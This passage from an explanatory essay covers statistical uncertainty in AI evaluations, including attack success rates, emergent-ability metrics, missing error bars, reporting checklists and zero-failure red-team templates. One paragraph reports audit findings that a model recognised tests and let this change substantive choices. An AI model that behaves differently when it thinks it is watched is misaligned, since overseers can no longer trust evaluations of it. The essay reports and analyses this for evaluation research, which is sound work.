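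Chouldechova and colleagues propose two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates valid. The first, *conceptual coherence*, requires the underlying quantities to be worth comparing. In their example, a medical trial compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. More patients would make both numbers more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless. Comparing 89% with 31% fails this condition, as does comparing Grok 3's voting score with a rival's single-answer score.

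The second condition, *measurement validity*, is that each rate must measure the quantity it stands for. This can fail even when the number of attempts is the same. In the study with 160 requests, some categories had success rates of 80% to 94% without any attack. One was adult content, where a tall bar mostly reflects badly chosen requests, such as a question about how adult websites' subscriptions work.

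The judge can cause the same failure if it makes more mistakes on one model than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each type of attack. They warn that testers often can't correct such problems afterwards unless they kept detailed records of every response.

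### Did new abilities appear suddenly?

An older dispute is about charts in which abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected many examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. On tasks such as arithmetic, smaller models scored close to zero or no better than guessing, while larger models' scores rose steeply. This worried safety researchers because a dangerous ability might appear with as little warning.

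In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric could create these jumps. Many of the tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and the digits are independent, it gets an answer with *L* digits right with probability *p*^*L*. Steady progress on single digits then looks like this:

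| Accuracy per digit | Whole answer right, 5 digits | Whole answer right, 10 digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |

The 10-digit results look almost flat and then rise sharply on a linear axis, but on a log axis they rise smoothly, in steps that get slightly smaller. Small tests exaggerate the jump further, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% would score zero on about 90% of 100-question tests.

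Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on the GPT-3 family of models. When they scored arithmetic answers by how many changes would make them correct, instead of all-or-nothing, performance improved gradually with model size. With larger test sets, the smaller models also scored above zero. In BIG-Bench, a collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed jumps occurred under two metrics, one of which required an exact match. The researchers also produced similar jumps in image models by choosing a suitable metric.

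Wei replied that all-or-nothing metrics are often the ones people care about. Someone who asks for a sum, for example, may have no use for a nearly right answer. This is a good reason to keep such metrics, but it doesn't show that the jumps were unpredictable. Researchers could have seen from gradual progress on single digits that a rise was coming.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) challenged the explanation more directly. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, instead of by size. On some tasks, performance was no better than guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, and then it improved. The pattern remained with metrics that give partial credit. So the choice of metric explains many of the sudden jumps, particularly in arithmetic, but probably not all of them.

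For safety charts, both kinds of metric are useful. If an attack requires ten steps and fails when any step fails, a model that improves from 80% to 90% success per step goes from completing 11% of attacks to 35%. The increase in danger is real, even though the model improves gradually. A chart of completed attacks shows the current risk, and a second panel with the success rate per step would show much earlier that the risk is about to grow.

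## How often is uncertainty left out, and why?

Most papers that introduce a new test for language models compare scores without any measure of uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 such papers and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Readers of the other 374 or so must judge for themselves whether a gap between two models could be due to chance.

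### Papers that introduce benchmarks

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six major conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189. An AI model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then chose the final 445 and answered a list of questions about each.

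Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their average agreement across all questions was 0.524, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time. Agreement was probably better than average on the question about uncertainty, since a significance test is easier to spot than a contested definition. The true share could still be several points away from 16%, but the reviewers would have to have made a great many mistakes if most papers in fact report uncertainty.

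The statistic also describes papers, not charts. A paper with confidence intervals only in its appendix presumably counts as reporting uncertainty, so the share with error bars in the main chart could be even lower. Few of the papers were about safety, as 8.1% of the benchmarks (about 36 papers) measured alignment.

Most of these papers could have reported a basic standard error without running anything again. In 81.3% of them, at least part of the score came from checking whether answers exactly matched the correct ones, so the simple formula applies. But only 17.1% of the benchmarks included any randomly chosen questions, and 39.3% used at least some data because it was easy to get. An error bar can't show how far such questions differ from the ones the authors would ideally have asked.

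### What developers put in their reports

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used a reporting checklist called STREAM to assess each test of chemical and biological knowledge in three developers' reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them worked separately before all three settled any disagreements. They sent the results to the companies for comment.

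All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems in laboratory work. Only the Gemini report gave labeled confidence intervals for it, but it left out the human expert scores that the other two included, so no report gave readers both. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's chart of six tests and found that Gemini beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. Without the expert scores, readers could see how precisely Google had measured Gemini's results, but most had no way to interpret them.

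The report with the confidence intervals was also the least complete by the checklist. It fully or partly met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any single test, while the o3 and Opus 4 reports each met 11 for their best-documented test. Error bars are therefore a poor guide to how well a developer has documented a test.

Some of the missing details matter more than an interval would. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test in which the model picks one answer. When the test's makers required all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. An error bar around 59% would not have shown that the easier version might hide a difference. But on very small tests, the interval is essential. The Opus 4 report included a private test of bioweapons knowledge with only 33 questions, on which a score near 50% would have a simple 95% interval of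 about 17 points each way.

Three reports are too few to estimate how often uncertainty is left out, and Reed and colleagues deliberately picked companies that disclosed a lot. Some other companies had published no report on their main model or too little to assess. The comparison also excluded tests in which people attack a model.

Kaur examined harm rates in nine public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dated from 2023 to May 2025. Only one result, presumably the Claude 2 result described earlier, included both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. No document reported how strongly related trials resembled each other. Kaur calls the review preliminary and leaves the details for a separate paper. The review doesn't state how many harm rates the documents contain, so we can't calculate what percentage included exact counts.

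Kaur's requirement is slightly stricter than necessary, because readers can often recover the number of successes from a percentage and a denominator. A rate rounded to 3% on 400 prompts means roughly 10 to 14 successes. A missing denominator is a much bigger problem. The Wilson interval runs from 1.0% to 8.5% if 3% means 3 of 100, but from 2.7% to 3.4% if it means 300 of 10,000.

### Recent examples

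Newer documents are better in some respects. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, lets readers work out how many of the browser attacks described earlier succeeded and in how many scenarios. Kaur found less information than this for almost every rate in the older documents.

Denominators are easily lost when other people repeat the figures. VentureBeat reports a 78.6% success rate for 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6. That rate was without safeguards, and the rate with them was 57.1%. These percentages match 11 of 14 and 8 of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use test has 14 scenarios, so they probably describe 14 scenarios. If so, the Wilson interval for 78.6% runs from 52% to 92%, and the safeguards made a net difference of three scenarios. Even if the safeguards made no scenario worse, chance alone would produce a three-to-zero split in either direction a quarter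 of the time.

The same article mentions a 0% attack success rate across 200 attempts in a coding environment. If there were 200 independent attempts in total, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, by the rule of three. If there were 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, the upper bound would be about 0.04% at best.

A missing interval does less damage when the difference is large. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In other words, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% and Sol 41%. The announcement states these percentages without the number of requests, so here are the intervals for three possible numbers, treating the results as separate samples of independent requests:

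| Requests per model | Improvement, 95% interval | Astra's rate of non-refusal, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17 to 48 points | 3.4% to 19.5% |
| 200 | 25 to 40 points | 5.4% to 13.2% |
| 1,000 | 29 to 36 points | 6.9% to 10.4% |

Astra clearly improved on Sol in every row, but a security team that wants to know how often Astra still fails would get very different answers from 50 requests than from 1,000.

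Comparing a new score with one from an older document adds another source of variation. OpenAI notes in its GPT-5.6 card that scores for earlier models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from the values it published before. This warning is useful, but "slightly" could mean half a point or three points, and a three-point difference could erase a one-point lead.

Developers also describe uncertainty in words without giving a number. According to its change log, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now says that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings. This warning is correct, and no confidence interval could replace it, but an upper bound on the failure rate within the test would still be useful.

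*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 doesn't show how the model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test. Anthropic reported that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, the model's internal state showed that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. If the transcripts are independent, the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would be significant with about 370 transcripts per model, but separating Opus 5.5 from Mythos 5.1 would take about 17,600 per model. Adding error bars would help with both comparisons, but it wouldn't show whether the model behaves better or worse when it thinks nobody is testing it, which is cheema's main question.

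### The Evaluation Cards audit

The largest audit of AI results, *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), covers missing context but doesn't show how often uncertainty is missing. Its platform collects published results from leaderboards, evaluation software and contributors. In June 2026 it held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

Its main finding is that at least one basic setting needed to repeat a test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The limit on response length was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of these settings, while the outside testers' entries contained 16.6% of them.

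The audit's headline figures don't include a count of missing error bars. The platform's data format has optional fields for standard errors and confidence intervals, so Reuel and colleagues could presumably count how often contributors fill them in. But an empty field wouldn't necessarily mean that the developer left the information out, because some of the platform's data comes from leaderboards, which may not have copied an interval or temperature that the developer published in a paper.

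This problem also affects the audit's median completeness of 10.7% for benchmark documentation. Of the 635 benchmarks, 211 have a matching information card in the platform. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% on completeness and those without one scored 11%. The median therefore mostly reflects the two thirds of benchmarks with no card, some of which may be well documented elsewhere.

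A missing interval also matters when two organizations report different scores, because the gap may be due to chance. The audit found 181 cases in which several organizations reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores were more than 5 points apart. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold ignores sampling variation. If a model's chances of answering the questions correctly were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, two runs on the same 100 questions would differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time, purely because the model's responses vary. On 10,000 questions, a gap that large would practically never happen.

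Some disagreements between scores are clearly too large to be chance. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a 500-problem test, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organizations, and differences in setup are a much more likely explanation. If each score came with an interval and its settings, readers could tell these cases from ordinary noise. But 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the collection have results from only one party, so there is usually no second score to compare.

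### Faulty bar charts in the life sciences

Faulty charts are common outside AI research too. Lin and Landry (2024), in *Quantifying Data Distortion in Bar Graphs in Biological Research*, examined 3,387 papers published in 15 prominent journals in 2023. Of the 2,985 papers with bar charts, 874 (29%) had at least one chart with a fault.

This survey counted faults in how authors drew the bars, not missing error bars, so 29% can't be set against the 84% of AI benchmark papers without uncertainty. Among the faulty papers, 60% had bars that didn't start at zero and 40% had bars on a log axis. Another 12% had other problems, such as three-dimensional or overlapping bars. (Some papers had more than one kind.)

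Lin and Landry treat every bar chart with a log axis as a mistake, which is a stricter standard than many scientists would accept. If we count only bars that don't start at zero, the share of papers with a fault drops to about 18%. Still, their measurements support some of the concern about log axes. Bars on log axes typically understated relative differences by a factor of 4.6, while bars that didn't start at zero typically exaggerated them by a factor of 2.7.

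Driessen and colleagues cite two older surveys with similar-looking numbers. One found errors in 30% of the graphs in *Science*, and the other found 31% of the graphs in a medical journal ambiguous. Those are shares of graphs, while Lin and Landry report the share of papers with at least one faulty graph. The same error rate per graph would produce a much higher figure per paper, because a paper with ten graphs is counted if any one of them is faulty.

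### Why do authors leave it out?

The best direct evidence comes from a 2019 paper in which the visualization researcher Jessica Hullman surveyed 90 people who regularly make charts for others and interviewed 13 influential designers. Most respondents valued showing uncertainty, but leaving it out was the norm. They said they left it out because they didn't want to confuse or overwhelm readers, had no information about the uncertainty, didn't know how to calculate it, or didn't want their data to look questionable.

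Authors reported these reasons themselves, and people may not admit, or even notice, that they left out an interval because it made a result look weak. The last reason is fairly close to such an admission. The survey also wasn't about AI developers. Lack of information may explain why a journalist who has only a published average can't draw an error bar, but it's a poor excuse for a company that has every response from its own test.

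Some authors leave out error bars to keep a figure readable. CogniLoad, a 2025 test of how well models reason through long logic puzzles, put its confidence intervals in an appendix for legibility. This is understandable, because a chart that follows ten models over ten levels of difficulty would need 100 intervals. It is also much better than not calculating them, but readers who see only the main chart still get no information about uncertainty.

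Cost is a plausible reason for leaving out uncertainty in some cases, though I know of no survey that shows how often it is the reason. It can't justify leaving out the basic standard error, which can be calculated from a single run. Kaur points out that laboratories also already have everything they need to calculate an upper bound for a test with no failures. Repeated runs are necessary only to measure other kinds of variation, such as randomness in the model's responses.

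Even then, the cost depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, if a model writes 1,000 tokens for each of 400 prompts, one run costs $16 and ten cost $160. If it writes a million tokens for each of 400 long tasks, one run costs $16,000 and ten cost $160,000, not counting the text it reads. A developer pays less than its customers do, but ten runs of the second test would still use a lot of computing power. Training a model several times to see how much the results vary costs even more.

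Time may be a tighter limit than money. Reed and colleagues note that testing before a release sometimes happens under significant time pressure, which could explain why a developer skips repeated runs. Time pressure is a weaker explanation for leaving out the sample size. Secrecy is also a weak explanation, because publishing a confidence interval wouldn't help anyone build a bioweapon, even though a company may have good reason to withhold a test question about bioweapons.

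Some charts probably leave out uncertainty because the people who make them want a clear ranking. A company that has just announced its model as the best has little reason to draw error bars that overlap with a rival's, and a researcher with a new benchmark may want a leaderboard with an obvious winner. This is conjecture, but it could be tested by checking whether developers leave out intervals more often when their lead is small. The surveys described here didn't make that comparison.

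There is better evidence that some readers want simplicity. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who run or use evaluations, and all the policy specialists among them said that clear takeaways are needed because policymakers have little time for technical details. The platform's summary view therefore reduces the description of a metric to a sentence such as "Higher scores rank higher." A sentence on whether two models' scores are too close to tell apart would be as short and more useful.

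The life-science survey prompted a similar disagreement about causes. Lin and Landry blame a lack of training in data science. A reviewer of *Quantifying Data Distortion in Bar Graphs in Biological Research* thought it more plausible that authors want their results to look compelling enough for prestigious journals, and noted that the paper had no evidence favoring one factor over another. The reviewer's explanation fits bars that don't start at zero, which usually exaggerate differences, but it fits log axes badly, because they usually make differences look smaller. Habit seems a better explanation for log axes, since Lin and Landry describe using them on bar charts as standard practice in the field. Habit could also explain many of the missing error bars in AI papers, since most earlier benchmark papers didn't report uncertainty either.

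## What do reporting rules ask for, and do they work?

Several sets of rules now ask AI researchers and developers to report uncertainty. Most are voluntary, some don't cover attack tests, and they give very little guidance on drawing charts.

### Conference checklists

Authors who submit a paper to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, must say on a checklist whether the paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. If they answer "yes", they should state what variation the error bars capture, such as differences between training runs or in the choice of test data. They should also explain how they calculated the bars, what they assumed, and whether the bars show standard deviations or standard errors.

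The checklist also warns against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates. This can happen when attack success rates are low. If 2 of 400 attacks succeed, the simple 95% interval runs from −0.2% to 1.2%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.1% to 1.8%. Cutting the simple interval off at zero would hide the impossible part but leave the upper end too low.

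The NeurIPS (2022) guidelines also ask for the exact command and software environment needed to reproduce the main results. The *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* asks for the exact number of training and evaluation runs, and for a measure of variation with each average.

The NeurIPS checklist is compulsory, but authors may answer "no" if they give a good reason. The instructions suggest that authors could justify missing error bars by saying they would take too much computing power. That is a poor reason for leaving them off an attack success rate, because its basic standard error can be calculated from a single run.

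### STREAM and government guidance

STREAM, the checklist that Reed and colleagues applied to three developers' reports, is voluntary and covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge. One of its 28 criteria is reporting uncertainty measures and the number of runs. Others include reporting the number of test items, the scoring method and, if a model did the grading, whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other models. Version 1 excludes red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses.

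The draft guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, are also voluntary. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST, 2026) says the guidelines, known as AI 800-2, are mainly for technical staff at organizations that evaluate AI systems. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and advises evaluators not to generalize beyond what a benchmark was meant to measure.

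Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated runs of each test item should be a basic requirement, because an average can't distinguish a model that always fails the same tasks from one that fails unpredictably. It objects that the draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In their own study of 14 models, the researchers ran each task five times.

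The 12 successful attacks against model A could likewise come from 12 prompts that always work or from 120 that each work a tenth of the time. The developer could study the 12 prompts and try to fix the weakness they share, but the second pattern would be much harder to find and fix. A companion report from NIST, AI 800-3, has a real example from tests of ability. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of questions about simple tables and a set of logic questions, but their answers to each table question were more consistent.

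The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union also belong to NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that test AI. Its guidance for outside evaluators, *Best Practice* (2026), asks for standard errors, confidence intervals or their Bayesian counterpart, credible intervals. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* refers readers to this guidance. UK AISI researchers also released HiBayES in 2025, a statistical framework for analyzing nested evaluation results, such as repeated responses to related questions.

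The network's guidance puts safeguard testing out of scope, including automated tests of whether a model refuses. Some of its advice would still be useful for attack tests. For example, it advises evaluators who adjust their prompts or settings to do so on one part of the data and keep another part, typically 20% to 30%, for the final measurement. This prevents them from tuning an attack to the prompts they report results on. But keeping only 100 of 400 prompts for the final test would double the standard error of B's rate, from 1.1 to 2.2 points. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and testers with few prompts should probably write new ones for the final measurement.

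*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), goes further. It proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations and asks evaluators to disclose how they used automated judges and how far people checked them. But it also repeats a version of the overlap rule. In its example, two models answer 83 and 87 of 100 questions correctly, and it suggests that there may be no statistical reason to prefer either because their intervals overlap. That conclusion is right for this example. Even if the higher-scoring model got every question right that the other did, plus four more, chance alone would produce a four-to-zero split in either direction 12.5% of the time. The same reasoning would be wrong for models A and B, whose intervals overlap although the paired difference is significant.

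The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to NAAIMES, an appendix to the code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means a result should be correct for the conditions tested, hold in the real world, and come out similarly when someone repeats the test. A developer could hardly show that a two-point gap is real without an interval or a significance test, but these three requirements don't specify what a chart must contain.

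| Rule | Whom it addresses | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Authors of submitted papers | Error bars or tests, their method and the variation they capture, or a reason for leaving them out |
| STREAM | Developers who choose to use it | Uncertainty measures and the number of runs |
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Evaluators who choose to use it | Confidence intervals or standard errors |
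| International network's guidance | Outside evaluators who choose to use it | Standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers who sign it | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility |

The NeurIPS warning about impossible values comes closest to a rule about how to draw a chart. Neither STREAM's checklist nor the network's guidance mentions axes. A bar chart of failed attacks could include correct, labeled error bars and still start at 94%, which would make A's bar three times as tall as B's. An axis rule can be short. The UK's Office for National Statistics tells its chart makers to start bar chart axes at zero.

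NIST is also drafting templates for public documentation of AI models, which it plans to propose as an international standard. The draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), would be voluntary, but an organization could claim to conform only if it met every requirement. It covers only models, not added components such as safety filters, and this seriously limits its use for attack tests. In the Fable 5.1 coding test, for example, most of the valid responses came from an older model, so describing Fable 5.1 alone would not explain the result.

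### A template for tests with no successful attack

Kaur's template is for red-team tests in which no attack succeeded. Such results are easy to misreport. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% does not establish that every attack failed unless readers know the denominator and how the figure was rounded. If the figure was rounded to a whole percentage, 0% could mean 1 success in 400 attempts or 49 in 10,000.

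The same paper shows that developers also count different things when they report zero or near-zero results, so the denominators are not interchangeable. One OpenAI result covers repeated runs of a single task. An Anthropic result is a count of tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, while in a Gemini report the number of attempts ranges from 5 to 30 depending on the challenge's difficulty.

Kaur wants testers to complete 22 fields for each type of harm and each model. A caption has room for only a few of them. If no attack had succeeded against a third model in the invented test, the most useful entries would be these:

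| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of harm and attack method | Phishing requests, one fixed attack per prompt |
| Unit that counts as one trial | Prompt |
| Trials and successes | 400 and 0 |
| Responses per prompt | 1 |
| Upper bound for unrelated prompts | 0.75% (one-sided, 95%) |
| Upper bound for related prompts | 1.1%, if the prompts come from 40 templates with a correlation of 0.1 |
| Claim that the test supports | A true rate of 1% would probably have produced at least one success |

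The second bound in the table, 1.1%, comes from a beta-binomial model, in which the success rate varies from template to template. Kaur recommends modeling the relationship between prompts directly, and this is one way to do it. Dividing the 400 prompts by the design effect of 1.9 and applying the rule of three to the resulting 210 gives 1.4%, which is too high here.

But the template calls for either an estimate of the correlation from the run itself or an upper bound, and a run with no successes can't provide an estimate. When every result is the same, there is no variation to divide into differences between and within templates. Testers then have to use a correlation from an earlier test or show the bound for several plausible values.

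The last entry in the table comes from what Kaur calls a claims ladder, which lists the number of prompts needed for increasingly strong statements. Suppose a model's true rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A clean result on 138 prompts halves the odds that the rate is 1%. With 299 prompts, a model with a 1% rate has less than a 5% chance of a clean result, and with 458, a clean result cuts the odds of the 1% rate to a tenth. So 400 unrelated prompts meet the 5% standard, but with the related templates above, the chance of a clean result would be 6%, just above it.

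The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, a clean result has to cut those odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts if the unsafe rate is 1% and 9,204 if it is 0.1%. The template therefore asks testers to state the starting odds and how much worse one mistake is than the other.

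The most demanding fields concern the attack method. Kaur asks how often the method succeeds against a model known to be unsafe and how often it succeeds against an acceptable one. If the rates are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If they are 90% and 85%, the factor is only 1.5, because the method succeeds almost as often against an acceptable model. This is a good reason to test attacks on a reference model first. But few testers will know the rate for an acceptable model well, since measuring it requires a model already known to be acceptably safe.

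### Do checklists change what people publish?

Rules can get authors to add confidence intervals, but getting authors to use them is harder. Kenneth Rothman, an epidemiologist and journal editor, pressed authors in the 1980s to report intervals instead of p-values. In *Editors Can Lead Researchers to Confidence Intervals, but Can't Make Them Think*, Fidler, Thomason and colleagues (2004) examined 594 articles from the *American Journal of Public Health*, one of the journals involved. The share with confidence intervals rose from 10% to 54%, and the share that relied only on p-values fell from 63% to 5%. Yet very few authors mentioned the intervals when they discussed their results.

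Similarly, after the journal *Psychological Science* began to encourage confidence intervals in 2014, the share of its articles that included them rose from 28% in 2013 to 70% in 2015. The share changed less in a comparison journal. Almost all articles in both journals still used significance tests.

The Nature journals introduced a checklist for life-science papers in 2013. The NPQIP Collaborative Group (2019) examined whether papers on live animals reported four basic safeguards against bias, such as random assignment and blinding. None of 203 papers from before the change reported all the relevant safeguards, but about one in six did afterwards. Among similar papers from other publishers, only one did so in each period. This is good evidence that the checklist improved reporting, although most papers still fell short.

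A randomized trial at the journal *PLOS ONE* had more discouraging results. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned almost 1,700 manuscripts on animal research either to the normal process or to a group that also had to submit a completed reporting checklist. No paper in either group fully complied with the checklist. Only one item clearly improved, the description of how the animals were kept, which rose from 52% to 74% of papers. The Nature journals may have had better results because their editors checked the answers, but that study was not randomized, so other changes at those journals could also have contributed.

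The evidence from machine learning is weaker. When NeurIPS introduced its first checklist in 2019, the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half to about three quarters, according to a report by Pineau and colleagues on the conference's reproducibility program. NeurIPS also adopted a policy that year encouraging authors to share code, so the increase can't be attributed to the checklist alone. Authors marked the checklist item on error bars "not applicable" for 36% of the papers. Some of those papers were probably pure theory, but it is unlikely that all of them were.

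STREAM is too new for a before-and-after comparison. The three reports that Reed and colleagues assessed came out before the standard did, so they can serve as a baseline. Of the 23 criteria on the summary chart, eight were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, and seven were not met even partly by any report. Applying the same checklist to the companies' latest reports would show whether documentation has improved since, though not whether STREAM was the reason.

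Reuel and colleagues doubt that more forms will help. They argue that manual checklists duplicate work, produce records that are hard to compare, and have not been widely adopted. Their platform saves work by automatically filling in as much of each record as it can from published sources, but it can't fill in a sample size that the developer never published.

A "yes" on a checklist also says little about whether the error bars are right. An author could tick "yes" for a chart of models A and B in all of these cases:

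| Error bars on the chart | Problem |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of single results | A's bar runs from −14% to 20% |
| Standard error, without a label | Readers may take it for a 95% interval |
| Spread of five runs on the same 400 prompts | Leaves out the choice of prompts |
| 95% interval for unrelated prompts, although 40 templates produced them | Too narrow |
| Separate 95% intervals for A and B | Correct, but hides the paired difference |

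The detailed NeurIPS instructions would catch most of these problems if authors followed them and reviewers checked. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a test at the 2024 conference in which a language model compared the checklist answers of 234 volunteered papers with their text. More than 70% of the authors who responded to a survey found the assistant useful. The most common complaints were that it was inaccurate or too strict. The researchers also found that authors could get better ratings by inventing justifications, so the assistant is better suited to helping honest authors find mistakes than to policing dishonest ones.

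### Can software catch misleading charts?

A truncated axis is easier to check than a justification. *Graphical integrity issues in open access publications* (Zhuang, Huang and Acuna, 2021) describes software trained to find bar charts in scientific papers, read their axes and predict whether the bars are out of proportion to the values. Given one faulty and one correct chart, the software would rate the faulty one as more likely to be faulty about 92% of the time. The researchers applied it to 300,000 figures and estimated that 5% of the bar charts were faulty.

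That figure is hard to compare with Lin and Landry's 29%, which is a share of life-science papers rather than charts. If 5% of charts were faulty at random, a paper with seven bar charts would have a 30% chance of containing at least one faulty chart. The two surveys also covered different fields.

Because most charts are fine, even a good program for detecting faulty ones raises many false alarms. Suppose a program catches 90% of faulty charts and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. Among 1,000 bar charts, 50 of them faulty, it would flag 45 faulty charts and 95 correct ones. A journal could use such a program to decide which charts an editor should look at, but shouldn't reject a paper only because the program flagged a chart.

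General-purpose AI models can look for a wider range of problems, but they can also misread misleading charts. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) asked models questions about charts with faults such as truncated or inverted axes. On average, the models did no better than random guessing. Extracting the numbers into a table and answering from that, or redrawing the chart, improved results by up to 19.6 percentage points. *Is this chart lying to me?* (2025) collected 2,604 real charts labeled with 12 kinds of fault and found that the models it tested still had difficulty detecting the faults. Those models are now old, so current ones may well do better.

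Extracting the numbers from a chart works only if its labels are correct. It would have helped with OpenAI's GPT-5 coding chart, where the labels were correct but the bar heights were wrong. On the deception chart, it would have returned the incorrect figure of 50.0% for GPT-5. Comparing the labels with the bar heights would have flagged both charts.

Developers can run this check without image recognition, because they have the data and the code that draws the chart. Programs known as *linters* already check code for common mistakes, and VizLinter (2021) does the same for charts and suggests corrections. A developer's version could block a bar chart from being published if the axis doesn't start at zero, a bar's height doesn't match its label, an error bar has no description, or the sample size is missing. It could check whether two models got the same number of attempts, or whether the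 judge was equally accurate for both, only if the developer recorded that information with the results.

### Cost, clutter and false precision

The cost objection applies mainly to repeated runs and extra documentation. NAAIMES acknowledges that evaluators with limited resources may have to prioritize, but does not specify which items should come first.

Whether to add new prompts or repeat existing ones depends on what readers want to know. Suppose a tester can collect 2,000 responses from model B, and half of the variation in its results comes from differences between prompts. Five responses to each of 400 prompts would reduce the standard error from 1.09 to 0.84 points, while one response to each of 2,000 prompts would reduce it to 0.49 points. New prompts are therefore better for measuring the overall rate, if testers can write enough good ones, but repeated responses are better for finding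 out whether particular prompts work every time, which is what Princeton University researchers care about.

Clutter is a stronger objection, at least to the longest templates. A developer who completed Kaur's 22 fields for ten types of harm and five models would produce 1,100 entries. That is too many to print under a chart, but they would fit easily in a data file. ISED recommends disclosure in layers, with different levels of detail for different audiences. Lack of space is not a good reason to omit the details from conference papers either, because NeurIPS (2026) does not count technical appendices towards the page limit.

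Developers can keep jailbreak methods and dangerous test questions secret, as ISED recommends, and still publish sample sizes, success counts and intervals.

One objection to error bars is that they make a poor measurement look scientific. A narrow interval around a 3% attack success rate is no use if the judge misses most of the harmful responses or if the prompts look nothing like real attacks. But 3% looks even more precise without an interval, so it is better to include one and state what it leaves out. It also helps to avoid meaningless decimals. With 400 prompts, a single success changes the rate by 0.25 percentage points, so writing "3.00%" overstates the test's precision.

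ISED warns that fixed rules can also invite gaming. A developer who has to report an interval could choose the version of the test that gives the most flattering interval. Choosing the prompts, number of attempts and main comparison before the test would make this harder.

### A chart and caption for models A and B

The chart for the 3% and 5% example can use the two equally wide panels described earlier. The left panel's horizontal axis runs from 0% to 8%, and the panel shows each model's rate as a dot with its 95% Wilson interval. The right panel's horizontal axis runs from −2 to +6 percentage points, and the panel shows the difference (B minus A) with its paired interval and a vertical line at zero.

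The chart maker should print the values next to the dots, along with the counts "12 of 400" and "20 of 400", because people often share charts without their captions and the counts are the most important thing to keep.

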